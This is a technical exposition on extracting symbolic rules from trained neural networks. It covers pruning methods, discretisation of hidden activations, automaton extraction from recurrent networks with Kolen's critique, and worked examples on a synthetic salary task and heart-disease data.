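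Setiono also tested his penalty and deletion criteria on the MONK's problems, contiguity and parity. In the contiguity problem, the network must count the unbroken runs of 1s in a row of bits, and in a parity problem it must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Setiono reported that for many of these problems his pruned networks had fewer connections than those in the earlier literature. Because he did not claim this for all of them, his report does not establish that his networks had fewer connections than Optimal Brain Surgeon's on every MONK's task.

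Parity also shows that few connections do not guarantee short rules. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so pruning cannot remove any input. With four bits, eight patterns have an odd number of 1s, and no two of them can share a rule, so the rule set needs eight rules with four conditions each, however few hidden units and connections the network has.

### What retraining changes

Retraining makes it possible to prune many more parameters. Le Cun and colleagues started from a network for handwritten digits with 2,578 adjustable parameters. Their predictions of the rise in error were accurate for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500, or 60%, before performance changed noticeably.

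Retraining also changes what the remaining connections do. In the three-weight example, deleting A and retraining would raise C's weight from 1 to 2.2. A rule written afterwards would attribute an influence to C's input alone that the inputs to A and C shared in the penalised network. Step 5 does not detect this, because it checks the retrained network's accuracy, not its fidelity to the network before the deletion.

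Each round of retraining can also make the network fit noise in the training data. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared the two second-derivative methods on an artificial task with two overlapping classes and a network of 64 weights. When they retrained for 60 passes through the data after each deletion by Optimal Brain Damage, the error on new cases tended to rise. With Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusted the weights by formula, that error fell until 22 weights had been removed.

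A similar difference appeared in a network that controls a voltage in a photocopier. Cutting it from 65 weights to 34 raised the test error from 0.0124 to 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage and retraining, but left it at 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon.

Retraining is still sometimes necessary. On the artificial task, Optimal Brain Surgeon performed poorly after 24 deletions, probably because its error estimate was no longer accurate. Lu and colleagues removed about 95% of their connections, which would be hard to do on a noisy problem without retraining the rest.

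### Choosing connections without retraining

FERNN, a method that Setiono and Leow published in 2000, does not change the trained weights. It starts from a fully connected network with one hidden layer and looks for a cut-off in each hidden unit's activation values that separates the classes well. It measures this separation by information gain, the drop in uncertainty about a case's class from knowing which side of the cut-off the case is on.

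Suppose there are 100 cases, half in Group A and half in Group B, so the uncertainty about a case's group is 1 bit. If a cut-off puts 40 cases from Group A and 10 from Group B on one side, and the other 50 cases on the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the gain is 0.28 bits. The gain is zero if both sides are still evenly mixed.

FERNN keeps the hidden units with useful cut-offs and builds a decision tree from them. For each unit, it keeps only the inputs with large weights and writes rules for which inputs put its activation above or below the cut-off.

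FERNN leaves the trained network unchanged, so a user can compare the rules directly with the network that supplied them. Disagreements come from the small weights that FERNN ignores and from reducing each activation value to one of two intervals. With *NeuroRule*, they can also come from differences between the penalised network and the pruned one. If the training included a penalty, however, FERNN's rules still describe a penalised network.

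The drawback is that many small weights can together outweigh a large one, a problem Towell and Shavlik had found in unpruned networks. Setiono and Leow reported that FERNN's trees were about as accurate and as large as those from a method that prunes and retrains. This suggests that rule extraction does not always need retraining, though trees of equal size and accuracy may still use different inputs.

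### Which connections remain, and when to stop

Pruning the same kind of network twice can leave different connections. Goh and Abidi plotted both the minimum and maximum number of deletions for each penalty strength because the outcome varied. Some of this variation arises because several solutions may fit the data equally well. Reed and Marks describe an XOR network that learned a correct but unexpected solution because the four training points did not determine a unique one.

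Overlapping inputs have the same effect. In the *NeuroRule* data, commission is zero exactly when salary is at least 75,000. The class definition uses a salary boundary of 75,000 and does not use commission, but the final network had lost the salary bit for that boundary and kept a commission bit that is interchangeable with it on these records.

An accuracy threshold can also allow pruning to remove a useful input. Suppose a network classifies 97% of 1,000 records correctly, and one input bit decides the class of 40 of them. Even if deleting the bit makes all 40 wrong, accuracy is still 93%. A threshold of 90% would permit the deletion, and the extracted rules would have no condition for those 40 records. This matters most if they are the records the user wanted to find.

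Lu and colleagues set the threshold at 90%. On five of their eight problems, pruning continued until training accuracy was between 90.1% and 91.9%. The networks were more accurate before pruning, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold largely determined the final figure. On the other three problems, pruning stopped at 96.3% or higher, so another round must have lowered accuracy by at least six percentage points. Those three networks apparently had no dispensable connections left.

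There is no general theory of when to stop pruning. Hassibi and colleagues describe the usual practice of monitoring the error on cases kept out of training and stopping when it is lowest. On their artificial task, this error had a clear minimum with Optimal Brain Surgeon, but with Optimal Brain Damage and retraining it fluctuated too irregularly to be a reliable guide.

Pruning can also raise a network's squared error while improving its classification accuracy. When Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from an earlier digit network, the squared error rose tenfold on the training cases and by half on the test cases, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

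The user has many other settings to choose. *Neural Network Pruning and Pruning Parameters* compares two pruning techniques and concludes that their many adjustable parameters can easily cancel out their benefits. *NeuroRule* has at least six: the three constants in the penalty, the two tolerances and the accuracy threshold. Lu and colleagues advise raising the threshold when accuracy matters, which leaves more connections in the network and may make the rules more complex.

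## Reducing hidden activations to a few values

Pruning reduces the inputs to each hidden unit, but the unit still outputs a graded value. If the inputs are binary, this output can take only a limited number of values. The three hidden units in the pruned *NeuroRule* network together use seven input bits, so the hidden layer can produce at most 128 combinations of activation values. Lu and colleagues reduced these to 18 by grouping each unit's activation values into two or three clusters and using one value per cluster. With continuous inputs there is no such limit, and nearly every training case can have its own activation value.

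### Clustering by distance

The clustering is the first step of RX, the rule-extraction algorithm in *NeuroRule*. It works as follows for each hidden unit:

1. Choose a distance ε between 0 and 1, and make the activation value for the first training case the centre of a cluster.
2. For each further case, find the nearest centre. If it is within ε, add the case to that cluster. Otherwise, make the case's activation value the centre of a new cluster.
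3. After the last case, replace each centre by the average of its cluster.
4. Replace every activation value by its cluster's average and check the network's accuracy.
5. If the accuracy is below the required level, reduce ε and start again.

As printed, the algorithm adds each new member's value to the running total of the most recently opened cluster, probably by mistake. With ε = 0.6 and activation values of 0.0, 1.0 and 0.2, in that order, the second cluster's average would be 1.2, outside the range of the hyperbolic tangent.

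The centres don't move until step 3, so the result depends on the order of the training cases. Suppose three cases have activation values of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and ε is 0.6. If the cases come in that order, 0.0 becomes a centre, 0.5 joins it, and 1.0 is too far away and starts a second cluster. If 0.5 comes first, both other values are within 0.6 of it, so there is only one cluster.

This can change the classification. Suppose the unit connects to the Group A output with a weight of 6 and the rest of the network contributes −3.6. The pruned network then puts only the case with an activation of 1.0 in Group A.

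| Order of the cases | Cluster averages | Cases in Group A after clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.25 and 1.0 | The case at 1.0 |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.75 and 0.0 | The cases at 0.5 and 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | None |

If the accuracy check fails, reducing ε does not necessarily lead to the same clusters. When 0.5 comes first, every ε of 0.5 or more gives one cluster and every smaller ε gives three, so no ε produces the two clusters that were enough in the first row. The same network could therefore yield a longer table of rules just because the records were in a different order. Lu and colleagues generated their records at random, so the order was arbitrary. They do not report whether shuffling the records changed the clusters.

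The algorithm also uses ε without regard to the unit's outgoing weights. Changing an activation value by 0.3 changes an output's weighted sum by 0.3 if the outgoing weight is 1, but by 2.4 if the weight is 8, which is enough to raise an output from 0.5 to 0.92. The accuracy check is the only protection against such large changes in the output.

### Merging intervals by class

In *NeuroLinear*, Setiono and Liu replaced this clustering with Chi2, an algorithm that sorts the activation values first, so the order of the cases no longer matters. Each distinct value starts as its own interval. Chi2 then merges neighbouring intervals if they contain a similar mix of classes, which it measures with the χ² statistic:

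χ² = sum of (A − E)²/E

The sum runs over each class in each of the two intervals. A is the number of cases found there, and E is the number expected if both intervals had the same mix. For example, if two intervals hold ten cases each, and 15 of the 20 cases belong to Group A, then E is 7.5 for Group A in each interval. Four invented pairs of intervals give these values:

| First interval | Second interval | χ² |
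|---|---|---|
| 1 case from A | 1 case from A | 0.1 |
| 1 case from A | 1 case from B | 2.0 |
| 8 from A, 2 from B | 7 from A, 3 from B | 0.27 |
| 7 from A, 3 from B | 1 from A, 9 from B | 7.5 |

(When a class is missing from both intervals, E would be zero and the division would fail, so Chi2 sets E to 0.05. This accounts for the 0.1 in the first row.)

Chi2 merges the pair of intervals with the lowest χ² if that χ² is below a critical value. With two classes and a significance level of 0.5, the critical value is about 0.45, which permits the merges in the first and third rows. When no more pairs qualify, Chi2 raises the critical value and goes through the hidden units again. It stops merging a unit's intervals when the next merge would put two cases from different classes in the same interval on every hidden unit.

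The critical value keeps rising, so even the pair with a χ² of 7.5 could merge. The statistic mainly determines the order in which intervals merge, and merging continues until the conflict check ends it. A unit whose values all end up in one interval does not help to distinguish the classes and can be left out of the rules. In the heart-disease network, one hidden unit kept two intervals and the other kept three.

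FERNN cuts each hidden unit's activation range only once, at the point with the highest information gain. This avoids choosing ε or a critical value, but it does not suit a unit whose middle values indicate a different class from its extremes. Suppose 25 cases from Group B have low activation values, 50 from Group A have middling ones, and another 25 from Group B have high ones. The best single cut gains only 0.31 bits, while two cuts would gain the full 1 bit. FERNN would have to use another hidden unit to separate the remaining cases, whereas Chi2 could keep three intervals.

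### True classes or the network's outputs

Methods that choose intervals by class need a label for every training case. The label can be the case's true class or the class the network gives it, and the two differ whenever the network is wrong. An invented hidden unit shows what depends on this choice:

| Cases | Activation value | True class | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.8 | B | B |
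| 2 | 0.3 | A | B |
| 4 | 0.9 | A | A |

A rule with a single cut can separate the cases in two ways:

| Position of the cut | Gain with true classes | Gain with network's outputs | Accuracy of the rule | Fidelity of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −0.8 and 0.3 | 0.97 bits | 0.42 bits | 100% | 80% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.42 bits | 0.97 bits | 80% | 100% |

The method corrects the network's two mistakes when the labels are the true classes. This is useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but the resulting rule describes the data better than it describes the network. Someone who wants to find out what the network does, including its mistakes, has to use the network's outputs as labels.

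Setiono and Liu do not specify which labels they gave Chi2, but their results suggest they used the network's outputs. The heart-disease network and the rules each classified 230 of the 267 training cases correctly (86.14%). X2R, the program that generated the rules, fits its labels perfectly if there are no conflicts. If those labels had been the true classes, the rules should have been correct on all 267 cases.

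If this inference is correct, the rules agree with the pruned network on every training case. They can still disagree on new cases, because two activation values in the same interval may lead to different outputs. Setiono and Liu call the rules' fidelity high but give no figure. In classifying new sonar signals, the pruned networks averaged 88.63% accuracy and the rules 85.39%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 3.2% of the cases, and possibly many more.

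RX relies less on the true class labels, using them only to check accuracy. The clustering uses only distances between activations, and the classes in the rule table come from passing the cluster averages through the output layer. The accuracy check cannot detect changes in predicted class that cancel out. Counting the records whose predicted class changed would reveal them and take no more work.

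### Straight lines instead of fixed values

Some networks predict a number, such as a price, rather than a class. Replacing their activations with a few constants would turn a smooth prediction into a step function. REFANN, which Setiono, Leow and Thong described in *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox* (2000), instead replaces the hyperbolic tangent with three straight lines. The rules then give a linear equation for each region of the input space.

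Let x be a hidden unit's weighted sum and xₘ the largest such sum in the training data. The middle line is L(x) = x, which has the same slope as the curve at zero. The line on the right touches the curve at xₘ, and the line on the left is its mirror image. The middle and right-hand lines meet at:

x₀ = (tanh(xₘ) − xₘ · s) / (1 − s), where s = 1 − tanh²(xₘ)

If xₘ is 2, the slope s is 0.071 and x₀ is 0.885. Beyond that point the line is L(x) = 0.823 + 0.071x.

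| Weighted sum | Hyperbolic tangent | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| 0.885 | 0.709 | 0.885 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

The error is greatest where the lines meet, but stays below 0.24, the difference between 1 and tanh(1), even for very large xₘ. For weighted sums within the training range, approximating a hidden unit therefore changes the prediction by at most 0.24 times the magnitude of its outgoing weight. REFANN derives its equations directly from the network's weights, so it doesn't require a choice between true values and network outputs as labels.

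With H hidden units there are up to 3ᴴ regions, but REFANN produces equations only for those that contain data. One network, trained to predict the performance of computer processors, had one hidden unit left after pruning and could be approximated with two equations. The network's typical (root-mean-square) error on test cases was 15.8, compared with 21.5 for the equations and 42.5 for ordinary linear regression.

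Setiono and colleagues also measured the average error on ten data sets before pruning, after pruning, and after replacing the activation curves with straight lines, which separates two effects that most studies report together. Pruning changed the error by about 6% at most and reduced it on two data sets. The straight lines increased it on all ten, by between 0.1% and 21%. In these experiments, simplifying the activations usually increased the error more than removing connections did. However, the networks had already been trained with a weight penalty before pruning, so the comparison does not show how the penalty affected the error.

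The largest increase was on an artificial task with five hidden units and about 35 equations. Setiono and colleagues concluded that three lines are too crude for strongly nonlinear problems and advised using the network itself for predictions on such problems. They also suggested fitting the lines more closely, or clustering the activations of all hidden units together to reduce the number of equations.

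### Discretising during training

Discretising activations after training does damage because the network has learned to use graded values. Training with discrete activations from the start avoids this, and some early attempts to do so used recurrent networks. Blasig's penalty works indirectly, by favouring weights that push each unit to its extremes. The codebooks later used in language models build in a similar restriction.

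A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its hidden activations after each symbol, called its state, feed back into it with the next symbol. Researchers often compared such networks with finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a row of bits contains an even number of 1s by switching states at every 1.

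To extract an automaton from a trained recurrent network, researchers clustered the hidden states it passed through and treated each cluster as one state of the automaton. Rounding activations this way is riskier than in a classifier with one hidden layer. The classifier uses the rounded activations once, but a recurrent network carries any rounding error into the next step, where it may grow.

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) describes two ways of moving the discretisation into training. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) replaced the continuous activation function with a step function, so that n units had at most 2ⁿ states. They kept the continuous function for calculating weight changes, because a step function is flat except at its jump and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Das and Mozer (1994) made clustering part of training, which constrained the network's states to form stable clusters.

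An automaton taken from Zeng and colleagues' network can match it exactly, because the network's step function allows only discrete states. But the step function also limits what the network can learn, and the automaton may be quite different from anything a network with continuous units would have learned. Kolen doubted that the network clustered its own states, since a step function puts every state at a corner of the state space, as in a digital circuit. He also pointed out that efficient algorithms for learning finite automata already existed.

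### Kolen's objection

Kolen mainly argued against clustering the states of continuous recurrent networks. In automata theory, two states count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering groups states by distance instead, but two states that are close together may behave differently later.

One of his examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the fractional part. He divided the range into three equal regions, A, B and C. Two nearby starting points show the problem:

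| Step | Starting at 0.10 | Region | Starting at 0.11 | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | A | 0.11 | A |
| 1 | 0.20 | A | 0.22 | A |
| 2 | 0.40 | B | 0.44 | B |
| 3 | 0.80 | C | 0.88 | C |
| 4 | 0.60 | B | 0.76 | C |

Someone who sees only the regions would conclude that C leads to B or C, apparently at random, although the rule is deterministic. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because the gap between the two points doubles at every step. Even a gap of 0.001 exceeds half the range after nine steps.

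Kolen showed that a recurrent network with three state units can behave in the same way. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, all with the same output. By the 17th step some points gave one output and some the other, and by the 50th they had spread across the whole region the network visits.

He also argued that the choice of regions can determine how complex a system appears to be. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is to the left or right of a line. The record consists of runs of "right" and "left" whose lengths differ by at most one. Recognising such records for wheels of all speeds requires matching two counts of any size. A finite automaton cannot do this, but a context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of description, can. If the observer uses three regions instead of two for the same wheels, there are three counts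 to match, which requires a still more powerful context-sensitive grammar.

Kolen exempted feed-forward networks such as those in *NeuroRule*. Clustering works in these networks because each layer keeps neighbouring points together and there is no feedback to magnify small differences. His point about the observer's choices still partly applies. The number of clusters RX finds depends on ε and on the order of the data, so a statement that a hidden unit "has three states" partly describes the clustering.

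He accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. His objection applies to people who present the automaton as an explanation of the network.

### Networks that keep their states apart

The main reply came in 1996 from Casey and from Omlin and Giles. Casey proved that if a recurrent network simulates a finite automaton and small disturbances to the network's state do not change the result, its state space must contain separate regions that correspond to the automaton's states. Dividing the space finely enough can then recover the automaton. Omlin and Giles showed how to build such networks by setting the weights directly, and proved that with large enough weights the states remain distinct however long the input is.

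A single invented unit shows how this works. It has to remember whether the last command was "set" or "reset":

new state = tanh(3 × old state + 6 × command)

The command is 1 for "set", −1 for "reset" and 0 for "hold". If the state is at least 0.5, a "hold" takes it to at least tanh(1.5), or 0.905. Even if noise then lowers it by 0.4, it is still above 0.5, and the next "hold" brings it back up. The same applies below −0.5, and a "set" or "reset" reliably moves the unit from one side to the other. After the first "set" or "reset", the state never lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Any dividing line in that gap gives the same two states, so they are a property of the unit and not of the observer's choice of line.

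If the weight on the old state were 0.9 instead of 3, each "hold" would shrink the state by at least a tenth. After 20 holds, the state would be within 0.13 of zero, and a little noise could flip its sign. This unit would pass a test on short sequences but fail on long ones, so two clusters found in the short sequences would misrepresent its memory.

The reply therefore covers networks that carry out an automaton's computation reliably on sequences of any length. It does not show that a particular trained network is one of them. High accuracy on short training sequences is not enough to show this, and Omlin and Giles constructed their weights instead of learning them from examples. The reply also does not cover chaotic networks like Kolen's, or networks that count without a fixed limit.

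Later work relied less on distances between states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a learning algorithm by Dana Angluin that runs the trained network on chosen sequences to see how it classifies them. The algorithm treats two beginnings as the same state until it finds a continuation that, when added to both, gives sequences the network classifies differently. This is close to the definition Kolen wanted. The labels come from the network, so the method aims at fidelity. But if no finite automaton matches the network's behaviour, any automaton the method returns will classify some sequence differently from the network, possibly one longer than any the method tried.

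## Writing out the rules, with two worked examples

After discretisation, a network with one hidden layer can be written as a few small tables. One table gives the class for every combination of hidden values, and the others give the value of each hidden unit for different inputs. Rules from the first table have conditions such as "hidden unit 2 is at 0", which mean nothing to a user. The last step, rule substitution, replaces each of these conditions with the inputs that produce it.

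### The network for Function 2

Lu and colleagues demonstrated the whole procedure on a problem they call Function 2. It puts a person in Group A if one of these descriptions fits, and in Group B otherwise:

- under 40, with a salary from 50,000 to 100,000
- at least 40 but under 60, with a salary from 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary from 25,000 to 75,000

Only age and salary matter; the other seven attributes, including commission, are irrelevant. The program that generated the 1,000 training records also added noise, with a perturbation factor of 5%.

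The network started with 86 coded bits, a constant input, four hidden units and 356 connections. Pruning left 17 connections, three hidden units and seven of the bits:

| Bit | Equals 1 when | Hidden units it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | salary is at least 125,000 | 1 |
| 2 | salary is at least 100,000 | 2 |
| 4 | salary is at least 50,000 | 3 |
| 5 | salary is at least 25,000 | 3 |
| 13 | commission is above zero | 1 and 3 |
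| 15 | age is at least 60 | 1 and 3 |
| 17 | age is at least 40 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Eleven connections run from the bits to the three hidden units, and six run from the hidden units to the two outputs. These make up all 17 connections, so pruning must have removed those from the constant input, which supplied the thresholds. A hidden unit whose inputs are all 0 therefore has an activation of tanh(0), which is 0.

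Lu and colleagues write that bit 17 is 1 for ages from 20 to 40. This seems to be a slip, because their thermometer coding makes the bit 0 for those ages. Their final rules make sense only if it is 0.

### From hidden values to a class

Clustering left three values each for hidden units 1 and 3 and two for hidden unit 2, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Lu and colleagues passed each combination through the output layer. With α₁, α₂ and α₃ for the values of the three units, the Group A output is:

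| α₁ | α₂ | α₃ = −1 | α₃ = 0.24 | α₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Group B output is 1 minus the figure shown. Weights of about −4, −7.7 and −6.2 from the hidden units to the Group A output would reproduce the whole table to within about 0.01. For hidden-unit values of −1, 1 and −1, for instance, the weighted sum is 4 − 7.7 + 6.2 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is 0.92.

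Five of the 18 combinations give Group A, and three rules cover them:

- α₂ = 0 and α₃ = −1
- α₁ = −1, α₂ = 1 and α₃ = −1
- α₁ = −1, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = 0.24

All other combinations give Group B. Lu and colleagues require these rules to be perfect, meaning that a rule for Group A must not cover any combination that gives Group B. One can find such rules by starting from a single combination and dropping conditions as long as the rule stays perfect. Starting from 0, 0, −1, dropping the condition on α₁ gives a rule that covers three combinations, all in Group A. Dropping the condition on α₂ as well would make the rule cover 0, 1, −1, which belongs to Group B, so the condition on α₂ has to stay. The result is the first rule in the list.

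By the same test, the second rule does not need its condition on α₂, because both combinations with α₁ = −1 and α₃ = −1 give Group A. The extra condition does no harm to the final rules, but it adds work during substitution.

Eighteen combinations are few enough to check by hand. For larger tables, one can use X2R, which Liu and Tan (1995) presented as a simple and fast way to generate rules from discrete or numeric data.

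### From inputs to hidden values

The three rules mention only five of the eight hidden values, so only those five need rules of their own. Lu and colleagues listed the input patterns that lead to each value and arrived at nine rules, which read as follows when the bits are put into words:

| Hidden value | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|
| α₁ = −1 | some commission |
| α₁ = −1 | no commission, salary below 125,000, age 40 to 59 |
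| α₂ = 1 | salary at least 100,000 |
| α₂ = 1 | age 40 or over |
| α₂ = 0 | salary below 100,000, age under 40 |
| α₃ = −1 | no commission |
| α₃ = −1 | salary at least 25,000, age 60 or over |
| α₃ = 0.24 | some commission, salary at least 50,000, age under 40 |
| α₃ = 0.24 | some commission, salary below 25,000, age 60 or over |

For example, the hidden values for a 45-year-old with a salary of 110,000 and no commission are −1, 1 and −1. The Group A output is 0.92, and this person is also in Group A under Function 2.

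These rules are short partly because most input patterns never occur. Seven bits allow 128 patterns, but apart from the noise only 18 appear in the data, one for each pairing of six salary bands with three age groups. Commission adds no further patterns because, in the data, it is zero exactly when the salary is at least 75,000. This is also why α₃ is −1 for anyone without commission. Their salary sets bits 4 and 5 to 1, and these bits push the unit down to −1.

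### Substituting one set of rules into the other

The first rule for Group A requires α₂ = 0 and α₃ = −1. There is one way to get α₂ = 0 and two ways to get α₃ = −1, so substitution gives two candidate rules. One covers people under 40 with a salary below 100,000 and no commission. The other would require someone to be both under 40 and at least 60, so it can be deleted.

Each of the three conditions in the second rule has two sources, which makes eight candidates. Four are contradictory because they require either both some commission and none, or an age both below 60 and at least 60. The other four form two pairs. In each pair, one candidate adds the condition "age 40 or over", which the rest of the rule already implies, and the other adds "salary at least 100,000". The first covers everyone the second does, so the second is redundant. This redundancy comes from the unnecessary condition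 on α₂. Without it, there would have been four candidates and the same two final rules.

The third rule gives four candidates, of which one is possible. In all, 14 candidates reduce to four final rules for Group A, with Group B as the default:

| Rule | Salary | Commission | Age | Salary range in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 100,000 | none | under 40 | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| 2 | at least 25,000 | some | 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 |
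| 3 | below 125,000 | none | 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 | some | under 40 | 50,000 to 75,000 |

The substitution gives Rule 4 a condition on commission, but the paper's final list omits it. The omission does not change any classification, because Rule 1 already covers people of the same age and salary who have no commission.

The number of candidates can grow quickly in larger networks. If a rule has conditions on four hidden units and each required value has ten sources, substitution produces 10,000 candidates from that rule. A program can easily delete the contradictory ones, but to recognise the impossible ones it must also be given the way the bits encode the attributes, for instance that nobody can have bit 15 on and bit 17 off.

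### Where the rules differ from Function 2

Lu and colleagues describe the four rules as identical to Function 2, given the link between commission and salary. They need this proviso because none of the seven remaining bits marks a salary of 75,000, as the last column of the table shows, so the rules use commission instead. In these data, commission is zero exactly when salary is at least 75,000. Once commission is translated into salary, Rules 1 and 4 together make up the first description in Function 2, Rule 3 is the second and Rule 2 is the third. When they discuss their results, Lu and colleagues omit the proviso and write that the rules are exactly the same as the function.

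The rules fail for people who don't fit the pattern. Rule 1 puts a 30-year-old with a salary of 30,000 and no commission in Group A, but Function 2 puts them in Group B. Rule 2 has no upper limit on salary, so it puts a 65-year-old with a salary of 90,000 and some commission in Group A, although Function 2 sets the limit for that age at 75,000.

The network probably makes the same mistake for the 30-year-old. All of the person's remaining bits are 0 except bit 5, so α₁ and α₂ are 0 and α₃ depends only on the weight of bit 5. This weight must be strongly negative, because switching bit 5 on takes α₃ from around 0.24 to −1 among people of 60 or over with some commission and a salary below 50,000. The 30-year-old's α₃ is therefore close to −1, and the network assigns the person to Group A. Rule 1 describes the network correctly here, and the mistake arises because the network has not learned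 Function 2.

If the same person's salary is 22,000, the rules no longer match the network. All seven bits are now 0 and there are no thresholds left, so all three activation values are 0 and both outputs are exactly 0.5. The pruned network therefore favours neither group. In the discretised network, α₃ moves to its nearest permitted value, 0.24, which makes the Group A output 0.18 and puts the person in Group B. Rule 1 still gives Group A because it relies on the rule that α₃ is −1 whenever there is no commission, and that rule holds only for people who earn enough.

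None of this could show up in the test results, because the same program generated the training and test sets, with the same link between commission and salary. The pruned network classified all 1,000 test records and 96.3% of the training records correctly, and the noise probably explains the training errors. If pruning had removed the commission bit and kept the bit for a salary of 75,000, the procedure could have produced rules that are right for everyone.

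### Heart disease and rules with weighted sums

Every input in the Function 2 network is a bit, so we can list all the patterns that reach a hidden unit. A continuous input such as blood pressure makes a complete list impossible. *NeuroLinear* avoids this problem by stating the condition for each hidden value as an inequality over the unit's weighted sum.

Setiono and Liu tested this on the records of 297 heart patients from Cleveland, each with 13 attributes. They refer to the attributes by code, but the public data set gives their names. They rescaled each continuous attribute to run from 0 to 1, coded the discrete ones as bits, and trained the network on 90% of the records to output 1 for patients with heart disease. In their experiments, they set the constants of the weight penalty to ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.001 and β = 10.

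The network had 25 inputs and a constant, four hidden units and one output, which makes 108 connections. Pruning left ten connections and two hidden units. The only input to hidden unit 1 is the patient's sex, with a weight of 1.03 and a value of 1 for men. Hidden unit 2 has seven inputs:

| Input to hidden unit 2 | Weight |
|---|---|
| Chest pain of type 3 | 0.90 |
| Chest pain of type 1 | 1.76 |
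| Resting blood pressure (C4), rescaled | −1.35 |
| Angina during exercise | −0.61 |
| ST depression (C10), a reading from the heart's electrical trace, rescaled | −1.73 |
| ST slope of type 1 | 0.84 |
| No major vessel coloured in an X-ray test | 1.28 |

The Chi2 algorithm divided the activation values of hidden unit 1 at 0.77, and those of hidden unit 2 at 0.05 and 0.47. For a man, hidden unit 1 outputs tanh(1.03), which is just above 0.77, and for a woman it outputs 0, so its two intervals simply separate women from men. The two cuts for hidden unit 2 correspond to weighted sums of 0.05 and 0.51, because tanh(0.51) is 0.47. Two intervals and three intervals make six combinations:

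| Sum into hidden unit 2 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | heart disease | heart disease |
| 0.05 up to 0.51 | no heart disease | heart disease |
| 0.51 or more | no heart disease | no heart disease |

X2R covered this table with two rules and a default. One rule gives "no heart disease" for any patient with a sum of at least 0.51. The other gives it for women with a sum from 0.05 up to 0.51. The default for all other patients is heart disease.

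It remains to express the sum in the original units. C4 runs from 94 to 200 in the data, so its rescaled value is (C4 − 94)/106. C10 runs from 0 to 6.2, so its rescaled value is C10/6.2. After multiplying everything by 106/1.35, which gives C4 a coefficient of −1, one can rearrange both rules into a single test. A patient has no heart disease if

C4 + 21.87 × C10 ≤ T

where the threshold T depends on the discrete attributes:

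| Contribution to T | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting value for a woman | 90.07 |
| Starting value for a man | 53.95 |
| Chest pain of type 3 | +71.02 |
| Chest pain of type 1 | +138.20 |
| Angina during exercise | −47.83 |
| ST slope of type 1 | +65.93 |
| No major vessel coloured | +100.36 |

For a woman with type 3 chest pain and none of the other features, T is 90.07 + 71.02 = 161.09. For a man with the same features, it is 124.97. If both have a C4 of 140 and a C10 of 0, the left side of the test is 140, so the rules classify the man as having heart disease and the woman as not having it.

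Unlike a list of bits, an inequality on the weighted sum describes the hidden unit correctly for every possible patient, including kinds that never appear in the data. But the user has to calculate the sum to apply the rule, and cannot easily tell which patients it affects.

### Thresholds that no patient can meet

Setiono and Liu interpret the rules by fixing the discrete attributes and looking at what remains. Their first two special cases are women and men for whom none of the other discrete features in the table is present. The published rules are:

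- a woman has no heart disease if C4 + 21.87 × C10 ≤ 90.07
- a man has no heart disease if C4 + 21.87 × C10 ≤ 53.95

The arithmetic is correct, but no patient in the data can satisfy either rule. The lowest value of C4 is 94 and C10 is never negative, so the left side is always at least 94. The weights of hidden unit 2 also rule it out, because only C4 and C10 contribute to its sum in this group, both with negative weights, so the sum cannot reach 0.05.

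Everyone in this group counts as positive, regardless of sex. Setiono and Liu wrongly conclude from these two cases that a man counts as positive once his value passes 53.95, and a comparable woman once hers passes 90.07. Sex does make a difference in other groups, such as the patients with type 3 chest pain.

They also count 24 such special cases, but this leaves out the attribute for the coloured vessels. Including it gives 48: two sexes, three possibilities for chest pain (type 1, type 3 or neither) and two for each of the other three features. In six of the 48 cases, the threshold T is below 94 and every patient counts as positive. In three others, T is above 335.6, the highest value the left side can reach, and every patient counts as negative. C4 and C10 can affect the diagnosis only in the remaining 39.

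So a rule can be correct about the network and still give the user no information about any actual patient. Checking the range of each attribute takes little effort and would have caught both cases. It would not catch the problem with Function 2, because a salary of 30,000 and a commission of zero are each common in the data but never occur together.

### Splitting a hidden unit with too many inputs

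The methods in both examples depend on pruning having left few inputs per hidden unit, or on the user accepting weighted sums. If 20 binary inputs remain, a table of input patterns can have more than a million rows. Lu and colleagues deal with this by training another network for that unit alone:

1. Take the inputs that still feed the unit, and create one output for each of the unit's discrete values.
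2. For every training record, set the target to 1 for the output that matches the unit's discretised value, and to 0 for the others.
3. Insert a new hidden layer, then train and prune this subnetwork in the same way as the original network.
4. Discretise its hidden units and extract rules that predict the original unit's value from the inputs.
5. If one of the new hidden units still has too many inputs, split it too.

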